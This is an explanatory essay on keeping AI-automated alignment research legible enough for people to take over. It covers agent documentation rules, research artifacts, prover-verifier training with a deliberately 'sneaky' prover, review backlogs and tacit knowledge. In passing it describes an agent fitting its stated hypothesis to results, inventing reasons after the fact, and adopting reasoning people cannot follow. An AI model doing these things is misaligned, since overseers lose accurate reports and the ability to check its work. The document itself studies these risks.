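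The ninth of their ten "commandments" is "Record Everything". For each experiment, the agent writes a section in a single report, covering the goal, the hypothesis, the method, the files and lines of code it changed, the results, why the idea worked or didn't, and the next steps. The report has to include failures. The agent also keeps a to-do list of open questions, unverified claims and postponed work, and saves each experiment in Git, a system that tracks changes to files.

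Without the documentation rule, agents ran experiments and kept the results only in their context window, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once, so the results were lost when the window filled up or someone cleared it. Now the agent rereads the report, the to-do list and the Git history at the start of each session. Zimmer and colleagues consider documentation one of the most important categories of rule because it lets research restart from any point.

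Other commandments make the record easier to interpret. Agents may change only one thing per experiment and must label claims as verified, partially verified or unverified. One agent spent more than 20 hours trying to improve Muon, an optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training), and documented over 40 experiments. It found that one change improved the model's text prediction by about 3%, another by about 2%, and both together by about 5%. Anyone continuing that work would know what each change contributed, but they would have to deal with the agent's use of different names for its new method in different figures.

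Analyzing a failure can be more useful than achieving the original goal. In another project, Zimmer and colleagues had a method for pruning, which means removing weights from a model so that it needs fewer resources to run. They asked an agent to find out why the method gave inconsistent results. The agent concluded that it was mathematically flawed and, while studying why, found a different, more effective technique. A record of only the final technique would leave out how it was found, and someone might later try to revive the flawed method.

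Enforcement is looser than in the Anthropic study. The rules are instructions to the agent. Users can add automatic checks, but the standard loop has no monitor that blocks an experiment until the write-up matches the code. The agent also fills in the report after evaluating the experiment, so it could adjust its stated hypothesis to fit the result. The setup relies on the researcher to catch such problems by reading the report. In the pruning project, the researchers had invented the original method and knew the background, but people inheriting an unfamiliar project wouldn't have that knowledge.

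### Keeping the failed branches

In *The Last Human-Written Paper* (April 2026), Liu, Pei and colleagues go further and argue that a paper is the wrong thing to preserve. Researchers try things, fail and double back, then write as if they had gone straight to the answer. Liu and colleagues call the resulting loss of failed experiments and rejected ideas the "storytelling tax". They also describe an "engineering tax", the gap between the detail needed to convince a reviewer and the detail needed to run the work.

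A paper loses a lot of information when it omits details needed to reproduce the work and attempts that failed. Experts listed 8,921 requirements for reproducing 23 machine-learning papers, and the papers fully specified only 45.4% of them. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning research tasks, failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the money spent on 24,008 agent runs. Without a record of those failures, the next agent has to repeat them.

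The proposed replacement, an Agent-Native Research Artifact, is a folder of linked files. It holds the claims and the reasoning behind them, the code with a reason for each setting, the raw results, and a branching history of the project. When the researchers abandon an approach, the history records what they expected, how it failed and what they learned. When they make a decision, it records the choice, the alternatives and the evidence.

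Each entry also has a label showing whether the idea came from the user or the AI, whether the AI carried out the step, and whether the user revised it. An AI's suggestion keeps its label until the researcher explicitly confirms it. After a withdrawal, the labels would help the three people see which choices they could still ask a colleague about. They help less when agents work almost alone, because nearly everything comes from the AI.

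An agent writes this history at the end of each session. It goes through the conversation, code changes and outputs, and files the important events. Thorough records therefore take people little effort, but an AI decides what was important.

The format is meant mainly for AI readers. Liu and colleagues strip out hedges and connecting phrases to save space, and describe the result as "designed not to be read, but to be operated". People would ask an agent to turn it into a paper, slides or a conversation. Liu and colleagues call an artifact sufficient if a capable enough agent could reproduce its main claim from it without help, so an artifact could pass this test and still be unusable by people. If every capable model were withdrawn, there might be no trusted agent to explain the files. People could still read them, because they are plain text, but it would be slow.

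The experiments reflect this focus, since every reader was a Claude model. Liu and colleagues compared artifacts with ordinary papers and, where available, their code:

| Test | With the artifact | With paper and code |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the main content | 95.6% | 80.8% |
| Questions about settings and other details | 92.6% | 67.8% |
| Questions about failed attempts | 81.4% | 15.7% |
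| All 450 questions | 93.7% | 72.4% |
| Reproducing results from 15 papers | 64.4% | 57.4% |

Most of this gain probably comes from extra information rather than from the format. Liu and colleagues built the artifacts partly from expert checklists and logs of failed runs, which the comparison agents didn't have. On questions about the main content of published papers, where both agents had the relevant information, the gap was only about seven points (96.7% against 89.8%). The reproduction test may also overstate the artifacts' benefit, because the checklists used to build them resemble the marking requirements. The result on failed attempts is still important, because even a capable reader can't recover failures from a polished paper if nobody wrote them down.

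The test closest to continuing research used five RE-Bench tasks. Two agents started each task from the same official solution and tried to beat it within eight hours. One had a paper-style description, and the other had an artifact that also recorded earlier failures. The agent with the artifact made a useful first move sooner on all five tasks. On one task, it committed to a good approach after 9 minutes, while the other agent didn't notice the same idea until 395 minutes in. On another, the agent without the artifact tried an approach that the artifact marked as a dead end, gave up, and tried it again more than five hours later because it had forgotten the first attempt.

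The agent with the artifact did better on three tasks and worse on two. On those two, it stuck to approaches in the record, while the other agent found a trick for compressing the input in one case and patiently tuned a single design in the second. When Liu and colleagues repeated these two tasks with an older, weaker Claude model, the agent with the artifact won both.

These results suggest that records of past attempts help most when the reader couldn't have discovered as much alone. People taking over from a more capable AI might therefore benefit a lot, but two tasks and two versions of Claude are weak evidence for this. The losses are also a warning that people could just as easily treat an agent's list of dead ends as final, even though some of those approaches failed only because of the agent's limitations.

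Liu and colleagues also tested an AI auditor that checks whether an artifact is internally consistent. They planted 115 errors in 23 artifacts, and the auditor found 95. It caught every claim that cited a non-existent experiment or recommended an approach the history listed as a dead end. But it found only 5 of 23 experiments that pointed to a missing claim, and it rounded up the overall scores of 17 artifacts just enough to pass them. They conclude that an AI should list the problems and a fixed formula should decide whether the artifact passes.

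All of these tests used artifacts that an agent had compiled from existing material, so they say little about how well an agent would capture a project as it happened. That is the harder job, and the one that matters for resumption, because the reasons for a decision are easiest to record when someone, or some agent, is making it. The three designs differ most in how much of that reasoning they require:

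| | Anthropic mini-papers | *The Agentic Researcher* | Agent-Native Research Artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Objective, data and settings, checked against the code | Description of the method, with the files and lines changed | Description of the method, code and annotated settings |
| Reasons | Why the method should work, fixed before the result | A hypothesis, plus an analysis after the result | Reasons for settings and evidence for claims |
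| Failures | A mini-paper and score for each method tested, but no required explanation of poor results | Required, with an analysis | What the researchers expected, what went wrong and the lesson |
| Decisions | The chosen method, but not the candidates ranked below it | Next steps and the Git history, but no required list of alternatives | The choice, the alternatives, the evidence and who proposed it |
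| Open questions | Not required | A running to-do list | Questions in the history, and unresolved points from each session |

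## What does legibility cost in speed and quality?

Requiring legible research may slow an AI's work or make it worse in four ways. The AI has to write a record of what it did. It may have to give up methods that people can't follow. Training it to write clearly may make it worse at the research itself. And if people must understand each step before the next one starts, the AI has to wait for them. Researchers have measured how much training for clarity reduces performance, but only on school mathematics. For the other three effects, the evidence is mostly estimates.

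The idea of a legibility tax goes back to Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), although the phrase doesn't appear in the post. Leike distinguishes three taxes on aligning an AI system: lost performance, development effort and delay before release. He suggests measuring lost performance by the extra compute the aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. If the aligned model always needs two attempts where the unaligned one needs one, the tax is 100%.

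Leike argues that this tax matters less for automated alignment research than for commercial products, which lose customers to cheaper rivals. If the alignment work on a new model would cost 1% of the model's development budget, a 1,000% tax would raise that to only 11%. He thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax could be acceptable, depending on how much work there is to do. He worries more about delay, because if alignment research can't keep up with AI capabilities, developers would have to slow down or pause, which he expects to be very hard to coordinate. Developers can also buy more computing power much more easily than they can find more people who understand the research.

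### Writing the record and giving up opaque methods

Writing the record probably takes little time. Lermen (2026) assumes in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that a frontier model on current hardware produces about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. At that speed, a 4,000-token write-up takes four seconds. If the agent goes through 50 times as much text while drafting and correcting it, the write-up takes a little over three minutes, compared with about 30 minutes for each training run in the mini-paper study. This is a rough guess, and the agent has to try again if the monitors reject the write-up.

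Ruling out methods that people can't follow could reduce speed and quality much more. Lermen cites work on models that reason in lists of numbers rather than words, and warns that an automated researcher might adopt such techniques because they are efficient. A strict legibility requirement would forbid them, and the developer would lose any benefits they offered.

The mini-paper study allows a crude estimate for less extreme cases. A developer that refused every method from the last three quarters of a run, when the methods were more complex, would have given up about a fifth of the final score. But late, complex methods can still be comprehensible, so a rule that refused only the incomprehensible ones would probably have lowered the score less.

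Jan Kulveit argues in *Limits to Legibility* that demanding reasons can also make decisions worse. His main example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. It searched through possible sequences of moves and used a neural network to judge how promising each position was. People could look at the sequences, but the network's judgement, which depended on a huge number of past games, was hard to explain. Kulveit thinks human experts are similar, because their mastery often consists of trained judgement that they can't inspect.

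He expects several bad effects when people push too hard for explicit reasons. Experts invent arguments that played no part in reaching their conclusions, and when someone refutes one of these arguments, the expert may drop a judgement that was better than the argument. A Go grandmaster who had to play the moves that were easiest to justify would play much worse.

This could easily happen in the fictional sycophancy project. Suppose the agent chose a mixture of training conversations because similar mixtures had done well in hundreds of earlier runs, in ways it couldn't summarise. The rule requires a reason, so the agent writes that the mixture matches how often real users are wrong. The team finds that real users are wrong less often than users in the mixture are, changes the mixture and gets a worse model.

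One reader objected to Kulveit's post by pointing out that a Go program can defend a move without explaining it, by letting a doubter choose an alternative and playing on from there. This takes far more computation than playing well, and the person still has to work out the general lesson. Another reader mentioned KataGo, a later program that gives learners more information about the value of positions, and said there was no good way to know in advance whether this made it play worse.

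A third objection is more serious for alignment research. Outsiders can check Go grandmasters' expertise by looking at the games they have won, but nobody has a comparable record in AI safety. The commenter saw explicit arguments and testable predictions as two of the few tools available. Kulveit replied that people can look at past research and arguments instead, and compared this to judging high-level mathematics or good philosophy.

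His post offers examples rather than experiments, so it's hard to say how large the effect is. He also thinks society would benefit from somewhat more transparent reasoning. When people can't explain a judgement, he wants them to say so and describe the experience behind it.

That remedy may suit AI agents better than people, because a developer can count how often an agent's unexplained choices turn out well. The record could show that the agent had no explicit reason for the mixture, but its choices of this kind had beaten the alternative in 14 of 20 comparisons. This would give the three people who inherited the project a good reason to keep the mixture, but little idea of what to try when it stopped working.

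A rule can also require an agent to give reasons without limiting it to acting on reasons it can state. The monitors in the mini-paper study didn't grade an agent's motivation for its method, so the agent could still follow a hunch, although it might then invent an argument because it had to give one.

### Training a model to be checkable

The best-known measurement of the legibility tax comes from OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024), which trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics. A model rewarded only for correct answers became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible.

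They then tried a prover-verifier game. The prover is a large model that writes solutions, and the verifier is a much smaller model that scores how convincing they are. In the main experiment, the verifier was about a thousandth of the prover's size. The prover has two roles. As the "helpful" prover, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. As the "sneaky" prover, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier. Training goes as follows:

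1. The researchers split the problems into two halves, one for the prover and one for the verifier.
2. The verifier sees correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem and learns to score the correct ones higher.
3. The prover trains against this verifier, with a randomly chosen role for each problem.
4. In the next round, a fresh verifier trains on a mixture that includes solutions from earlier provers, so it learns from the tricks that fooled its predecessors. The prover also starts afresh.

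Ideally, the helpful prover would always be correct and convincing (completeness), and no sneaky prover of the same kind could get a wrong solution accepted (soundness). Kirchner and colleagues aim for approximate versions of both.

The reward that worked best was

$$R = \begin{cases} a\,V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $V'$ is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem. The factor $a$ is $+1$ if the solution's correctness matches what the prover's role requires, and $-1$ if it doesn't. For the helpful prover, a correct solution that scores 0.6 above average gets a reward of 0.6, and an incorrect one with the same score gets −0.6. But a correct solution that scores below average gets −1. The reward therefore penalizes a correct but unconvincing solution more than an incorrect but fairly convincing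 one. Kirchner and colleagues chose this design deliberately, because training went worse when the reward put correctness first. This design may also explain some of the lost accuracy.

The sneaky prover's errors became subtler over the rounds. An early solution to a problem about a lemonade stall rambled about the meaning of the word "lemonade". A later solution was to a problem in which two flatmates have 1,150 square feet to paint and a gallon of paint covers 400. It divided 1,150 by 400 and got 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it had the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three and each pay $25 too much.

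Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions that a small model can check are also easier for people to check. They asked 75 people to judge solutions, with 45 seconds for each. Excluding four people who did no better than chance left 15,983 judgements. As a model was trained only for correctness, people became slower and less accurate at judging its solutions. They became faster and more accurate over the rounds of the prover-verifier game. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as those of the model before training, and many more of them were correct.

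People also seemed to find the sneaky prover's errors harder to spot in later rounds, but this result comes from a pilot with ten people. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected it.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover was clearer but still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. It solved 60% of problems, compared with 80% for the other model, so it got about twice as many wrong.

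Kirchner and colleagues warn that their result may overstate the cost of legibility, because the model had to use the same text to work out its answer and to explain it. They suggest training a second model to write the clear version, much as a person might work on scrap paper and then write a neat proof.

### Separating the answer from the explanation

In February 2026, Kim and Lee trained a "solver" to get correct answers and then kept it fixed. A "translator" rewrote the solver's solutions so that a smaller verifier could check them.

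The translator also has two roles. The faithful translator must end with the solver's answer, even if that answer is wrong. The sneaky translator is given the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. The verifier learns to tell correct write-ups from incorrect ones, and its training alternates with the translator's. Since the solver chooses the answer, training the faithful translator to write clearly shouldn't make the answers worse.

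The translator was almost as accurate as the solver, getting 56.9% of 1,024 test problems right compared with the solver's 57.0%. Their answers matched 99.8% of the time. A prover trained in a version of the ordinary game got only 22.3% right.

The comparison probably makes the ordinary game look worse than it is. Its prover had to write a checkable solution straight away, while the translator started from a solution that the solver had already reasoned through. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this difference could be another main cause of the tax. The new method also needs two long pieces of text for each problem instead of one, so it loses less accuracy but uses more computing. If Leike is right about automated alignment research, that is a good trade.

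More importantly, Kim and Lee didn't test legibility on people. They observed that the write-ups generally became shorter and more structured, which is encouraging but doesn't show that people could check them more easily. This matters because 43% of the solver's answers were wrong, and the faithful translator is meant to write those up too.

Both experiments are weak evidence about how much legibility slows research or lowers its quality. Each problem has one known answer, and training depends on knowing it. The solutions take well under a minute to judge and use methods taught in school. In the sycophancy project, nobody has an answer key, the evidence comes from six weeks of experiments, and the people taking over may not know the methods. The effect could be larger there because more of the work is hard to put into words, or smaller because researchers already need to write down a lot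 to keep a long project on track.

Even perfect results on these tests would mainly help people check solutions. Kirchner and colleagues count a solution as legible if people can tell whether it is correct, regardless of how the model reached it. Kim and Lee's translator only has to match the solver's final answer, so it could give a valid argument unrelated to the solver's own. That is fine for an arithmetic problem, but people continuing a research project would want to know why the agent chose its approach.

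### Waiting for people to understand

If the AI has to stop until people understand what it has done, the delay can cancel most of its speed. Let $u$ be the share of the original research time that human understanding still takes, and let $k$ be how many times faster the AI does everything else. The overall speed-up is

$$S = \frac{1}{u + \frac{1-u}{k}}$$

Suppose a project would take people 100 working days, and the AI is 20 times faster. With no waiting for people, the AI finishes in five days. If five of the 100 days are time people need to understand the work, the AI does the other 95 days' worth in 4.75 days, so the project takes 9.75 days and the speed-up falls from 20 times to about 10.

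| AI's speed-up on the rest | No waiting | Understanding takes 5% of the original time | Understanding takes 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 20 | 10.3 | 4.2 |
| 500 times | 500 | 19.3 | 5.0 |
| No limit | No limit | 20 | 5 |

Speeding up the AI from 20 to 500 times the original speed less than doubles the overall speed if understanding the work takes people 5% of the original time. If it takes them 20%, the faster AI hardly helps. With an AI that fast, the developer would gain much more from clearer records, because cutting the time people need from 20% to 5% raises the overall speed-up from 5 times to 19 times.

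Nobody has measured $u$ for alignment research. Greenblatt's case for handover implies that $u$ is high for messy conceptual work, since he thinks checking such work isn't much easier than doing it. If $u$ were 80%, an AI that was 500 times faster would speed up the project by only about a quarter. For a training method with a clear mini-paper and a benchmark score, $u$ is probably much lower.

The formula also assumes a single project that stops while people read. Agents could work on something else in the meantime, or continue the project and discard the new work if people object. Either approach would keep the computers busy, but the developer would still have the same number of people to read the work.

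A software company faced a similar shortage of readers after its chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers there and counted their pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before merging. By April 2026, output per developer had roughly doubled. Total pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5-fold.

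The company mostly dealt with this by having people read a smaller share of the code. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. These figures imply that the number of pull requests with a human reviewer's comment rose by roughly two-thirds, while the number without one about quadrupled. People were doing more careful reviewing than before, but the amount of AI-written code had grown much faster.

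AI-written changes that people reviewed took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. The difference may partly reflect complexity that the adjustment missed. The company's target also counted merged changes regardless of how carefully anyone had read them. A laboratory that measured progress by benchmark scores would give people a similar reason to stop reading AI-written work.

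The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so less human review didn't cause an obvious drop in quality. He and colleagues caution that this measure could miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. It also doesn't show how well the engineers still understood their code. Code review spreads knowledge as well as catching mistakes, and a team that stopped reviewing code might notice the loss only when it had to work without AI.

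### Saving the reading for later

A developer can avoid the delay by having the AI write records that people read only if they have to take over. This makes $u$ zero during the research, but it leaves a backlog that somebody has to work through at takeover, when a delay would be especially harmful.

The agents in the mini-paper study wrote up 1,601 methods. If a person needs 30 minutes for each, reading them all takes about 800 hours, which is 20 working weeks for one person or just under seven for three. Thirty minutes is a guess, but it seems reasonable for reading a few pages, following an equation and looking at the code, without rerunning anything.

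The study's usual runs produced about 150 methods for each alignment failure in at most 48 hours, which would take 75 hours to read at half an hour per method. If a laboratory did one such run a week and employed one person to read for 40 hours a week, the backlog of unread methods would grow by 35 hours of reading each week. After a year, the reader would be about 45 weeks behind.

Lermen estimates a far wider gap for a larger operation. At 1,000 tokens per second each, 10,000 agents would produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full-time at 250 words a minute would get through an average of about 100 million words a day. The agents would produce about 10,000 times as much as the people could read. If computing capacity keeps doubling every seven months, Lermen expects this ratio to reach about a million by 2030.

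Most of those tokens would be intermediate reasoning, code and discarded drafts, so people wouldn't need to read them all. The estimate also assumes that the agents are almost never idle. Even so, people would depend heavily on summaries. Something would have to choose the one token in 10,000 that a person sees, and Lermen doubts that developers will have an AI reliable enough to do this.

As a compromise, people could read a small part of the record as the research proceeds. Suppose that reading everything would take 5% of the original research time, and people read only a tenth of it. With an AI that is 20 times faster, the speed-up is about 18, compared with 20 for no reading and 10 for reading everything. They would still have a backlog, but they would know the project's vocabulary and main decisions, and could ask the AI about anything unclear while it was still available. The choice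 of which tenth to read would matter a lot, since ten reports on changes of direction would probably teach them more than ten reports on small improvements to the same method.

### When legibility makes research faster

Clear records take time to write, but the studies of AI-written records suggest that they also help agents resume work and avoid repeating failures. A developer would therefore have some reason to spend time on good records even if it never expected people to take over.

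Legibility can also expose mistakes. Elizabeth's blog post *Epistemic Legibility* (2022), which Kulveit was answering, gives the example of an exact figure for English GDP in 1700, presented with the records and method behind it. She made the figure up, but a reader could check the records and find that it was wrong. The claim that England was historically rich gives a reader much less to check.

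The prover-verifier game gives some support for this. Kirchner and colleagues took sets of solutions, half of them correct, and had the verifier pick the one it scored as most convincing. In later rounds, when the prover wrote more clearly and the verifier was harder to fool, the verifier picked a correct solution more often. A developer could therefore recover some of the lost accuracy by generating several solutions and keeping the one the verifier scores highest. This takes more compute, but that is a smaller sacrifice than the lost accuracy.

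The faster the AI is, the less time people save by catching errors that it could fix by starting again. In the 100-day project, the AI takes five days alone, and waiting for people to understand the work adds almost another five. People would have to prevent about one complete rerun per project to break even. If the AI did the 100 days of work 500 times faster, a rerun would take less than five hours of working time, and people would have to prevent about 25 of them. Reruns also use computing, which makes both break-even numbers somewhat lower but doesn't change the trend.

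The strongest reason to read along is therefore to catch errors that starting again wouldn't fix. If the scoring program in the sycophancy project counted rude answers as honest, every rerun would produce a ruder model with a better score. Someone who read 50 of the model's answers would probably notice within an hour, before the developer trained its next model the same way.

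## Can written records carry research know-how?

Good records are worth making only if people can work from them. Sociologists of science have had doubts about whether they can since the 1970s, when they found scientists who had each other's papers but couldn't repeat each other's experiments. To explain this, they drew on the idea of tacit knowledge from the physical chemist Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi thought some of this knowledge was impossible to put into words. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) summarises his view by saying that an experienced researcher may recognise that a curve has the wrong shape without being able to explain how.

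Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, defines tacit knowledge more practically, as whatever scientists can pass on through personal contact but can't, or don't, pass on through formulas, diagrams or written instructions. His five kinds reduce to three for people taking over an AI's research. Some know-how could be written down but isn't, because its holder keeps it secret, has no space for it or doesn't realise the reader needs it. Some is left out because its holder does something important without knowing that it matters. Some comes only with practice, like speaking a native language grammatically.

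All three could be missing from the files of the fictional sycophancy project. The agent might not have listed the learning rates that ruined training. It might have depended on a quirk in a data-cleaning script without knowing it, and training on a huge number of similar tasks might have made it good at guessing which mixtures of conversations would work. A stricter documentation rule would recover the learning rates but not the quirk, since the agent didn't know about it, and it probably wouldn't give anyone the agent's ability to guess well.

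### Copying a laser

The classic study of this problem is Collins's *The TEA Set* (1974). The TEA laser is a gas laser that works at normal air pressure, where electricity tends to jump through the gas in an arc instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this with very short pulses in 1968 and announced the laser two years later. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version of the laser could build another in a few days.

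In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He later interviewed the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. The successful laboratories had visited or phoned one that had a working laser, or exchanged staff with it. Of the 12 transfers of know-how he mapped, four involved someone moving for a longer period.

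Scientists had left out some of the missing information on purpose. One member of the Canadian laboratory said that an article always contains enough to prove that you did the work, but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Others answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing.

Other details were missing because nobody thought to include them. Collins gives an example in Physics Today's *Q&A*. Someone who had seen a working laser would build a metal frame to hold a large capacitor close to the top electrode. The circuit diagram was correct but didn't show where the capacitor had to go, so someone with only the diagram would naturally put this heavy part on the bench. The connecting lead would then be too long and have too much inductance, which opposes rapid changes in current, and the laser wouldn't work.

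The written instructions could also be too strict. For one design, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which one laboratory found impossible. Another British laboratory had filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American one had used aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins thinks cooperation could have saved about six months and £2,000.

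Even the people who developed the laser didn't fully understand it. One had four contradictory theories of how it worked. Visits still helped, because a visitor could copy things that the host couldn't explain, but only if the host had built a working laser. Twice, people tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built one, and they failed. So if a developer wants a few employees to read the AI's records and later teach everyone else, those employees would probably need to run some of the experiments too.

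Collins qualifies his result by saying that a laboratory might conceivably reinvent the laser without help, and that he chose a new experimental field partly because tacit knowledge is unusually easy to see there. The papers were also poor. A later one was much more detailed, with scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. An American team that decided to follow it first phoned its authors to check the tolerances, and Collins published his study before the team had a result. He therefore shows that ordinary papers weren't enough, but says little about what a deliberately complete record could achieve.

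### When the missing detail is already in print

The sapphire case in the 2001 paper shows how a record can contain the right information and still fail. For about 20 years, a team in Moscow had claimed that sapphire crystals vibrate for an unusually long time once set in motion. Physicists measure this by a quality factor, which is higher the more slowly the vibration dies away. The Moscow team reported values of up to 400 million, but until 1999 nobody in the West had measured one above about 50 million.

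The Moscow team had described the method in a book, which appeared in English in 1985. The book recommended a film of fat, such as pork fat, where the crystal touched the thread it hung from, and a diagram showed a very short thread. Both details mattered, but the book didn't say exactly how much fat to use, and a reader could easily think the thread was short only to simplify the drawing.

A group in Glasgow learned the method by working with a Moscow physicist. They visited his laboratory for a week in 1998 and he visited theirs, but they still failed for months. On his next visit they spent 90 hours in the laboratory in a week and measured a value above 100 million. They had seen how short his threads were and how he greased them, sometimes by running them behind his ear. But mainly they learned patience from him. They had tended to accept a value after several runs gave the same answer,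 but he kept making tiny changes for days.

Teams could also succeed without personal contact. An Australian group briefly reported in July 1999 that it had independently repeated the result, using tungsten wire instead of silk thread. But a team can't know how long to keep trying unless it has some idea of how hard the experiment is.

Collins therefore recommends that papers report this difficulty, for example by stating that the first success took 17 months and 165 runs and that a new sample now takes about seven runs. AI agents could add such numbers with almost no effort, because their logs already contain every attempt. With these numbers, the three people who inherited the sycophancy project would have known, when their first run ended at 17% instead of 9%, whether the agent's own first runs had been just as bad.

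### When the experts are gone

Unlike the Glasgow group, who could visit Moscow, people taking over from a withdrawn AI may have nobody to visit. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used the history of nuclear weapons and interviews with designers to consider what would happen if a whole generation of experts disappeared. They argue that if design stopped and no new designers learned from the old ones, nuclear weapons would in a limited sense become uninvented. Anyone who wanted them again would partly have to reinvent them, even with the documents.

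The documents wouldn't supply engineering skill and judgement. The physicists who started the wartime bomb project thought the hard part would be producing the plutonium or enriched uranium. According to a newspaper summary in The Independent, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory, because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

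MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote three years after the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons. They worried that the designers who had seen their work tested would retire or die, and that their successors would have to judge whether changes in ageing weapons mattered. This resembles continuing a line of research, because the old documents can't cover every new question. Their warning remains untested, because the laboratories didn't lose all their designers. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons programme, along with the loss of materials, institutions and other skills.

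The case of Fogbank, a secret material in some American warheads, is closer to a test. A plant in Tennessee made Fogbank from 1975 to 1989, and the government then closed the plant. In 2000 the government decided to refurbish old warheads and needed more Fogbank.

GAO (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that manages the warheads, had lost the knowledge because it had kept few records and almost all the experts had left. In a response that quotes the report, reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency denied forgetting the recipe. It said it had to rebuild a complicated process from scratch, and that retirements had made this harder.

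Engineers built a new plant, but the Fogbank they made there failed its tests, and the reason suggests that even a complete recipe wouldn't have been enough. *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, a Los Alamos article, traces the problem to an impurity. The original purification process had left some of it in, and it changed the material's structure in a way that a later step depended on. The new process removed more of the impurity, which made the Fogbank worse. The original makers reportedly never knew that the impurity mattered, so they hadn't documented or controlled it.

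The new team worked out how much of the impurity the material needed and began adding it deliberately. The agency has said that it successfully produced Fogbank from spring 2008. The effort cost about $92 million, including $23 million for work on a substitute. *Curating the Stockpile*, by the campaign group NukeWatch, concludes that the government only had to give production some emphasis. That seems to understate the difficulty of a problem that took years to solve, but it's right that the loss wasn't permanent. The new team also ended up understanding Fogbank better than its inventors had.

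This was possible because engineers could test whether the material worked. Interviewing the retired experts wouldn't have revealed the impurity. People who take over AI research will probably face the same kind of problem, and will need computing power and good tests as well as documents.

### Full documentation and a lost design

Know-how can be hard to pass on in software engineering too, even though the program itself survives. Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, described an example in his essay *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). One group had written a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine. A second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language on a different computer. The second group received the annotated code and long written discussions of the design, and could ask the first group for advice.

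The second group still proposed several major changes that ignored the compiler's existing structure, although the documents discussed that structure at length. Their patches would have destroyed its simplicity. The original programmers saw this immediately and suggested simple solutions that fitted the design. Years later, after other programmers had kept extending the compiler without the original team, the original structure was still visible, but the additions had made it useless.

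Naur said the original programmers had a "theory" of the program. They could explain why each part was the way it was and see how a new demand resembled something the program already handled. He thought nobody could rebuild such a theory from documents alone, and suggested that a new team should usually throw the old program away and solve the problem again.

This is a single anecdote, and no comparison group worked without the documentation, so it can't show how much the documents helped. It is still relevant because the second group could run the compiler and check its output but had trouble deciding what to change. A team adapting the sycophancy method to a new model would have the same difficulty.

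Mathematics is the most favourable case for written records, because a proof is supposed to contain everything a reader needs. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The first proof filled more than 10,000 pages in several hundred articles by about 100 authors. Daniel Gorenstein, who led much of the work, announced in 1983 that it was complete. But one part depended on an unfinished manuscript, and Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published a replacement of about 1,200 pages in 2004.

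Daniel Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon set out to write a shorter and better organised second proof of the classification of finite simple groups while people who understood the first were still alive. Gorenstein died in 1992, the first volume appeared in 1994, and by 2023 the series had reached ten volumes. The articles that made up the first proof recorded most of the arguments, but a newcomer had little hope of seeing from them how the arguments fitted together or which parts were weak. Only experts could explain this, and even they needed decades to write it down.

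It's too early to know whether mathematicians could use the new proof without any of those experts. But the project shows that writing for successors is a separate job from recording results. An AI whose developer withdraws it abruptly can't do that job afterwards, so it would have to do it during the research.

### Is tacit knowledge just too expensive to write down?

In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000), the economists Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray offered a more optimistic explanation for these failures. They argued that people call knowledge "tacit" too freely. Much of it could be written down, but nobody has had enough reason to pay for that. A group may even have a written code that its members know so well they never look at it, so an outsider sees only a mysterious skill.

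This explanation fits part of the laser story. The scientists gained little from telling competitors everything, and once someone decided to write detailed instructions, the instructions included even drawings and part numbers. It also fits much of what is missing from ordinary research papers. But it explains Fogbank less well. In 1980 nobody could have paid a technician to describe the impurity's role, because nobody knew it had one. The developer would have had to pay for more research, which is much more expensive than writing.

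Collins accepts that scientists often come to notice and explain things they used to do without realising it. He adds that new experiments always go through a stage when nobody fully understands them. Alignment research is likely to stay at that stage for a long time, because the models keep changing.

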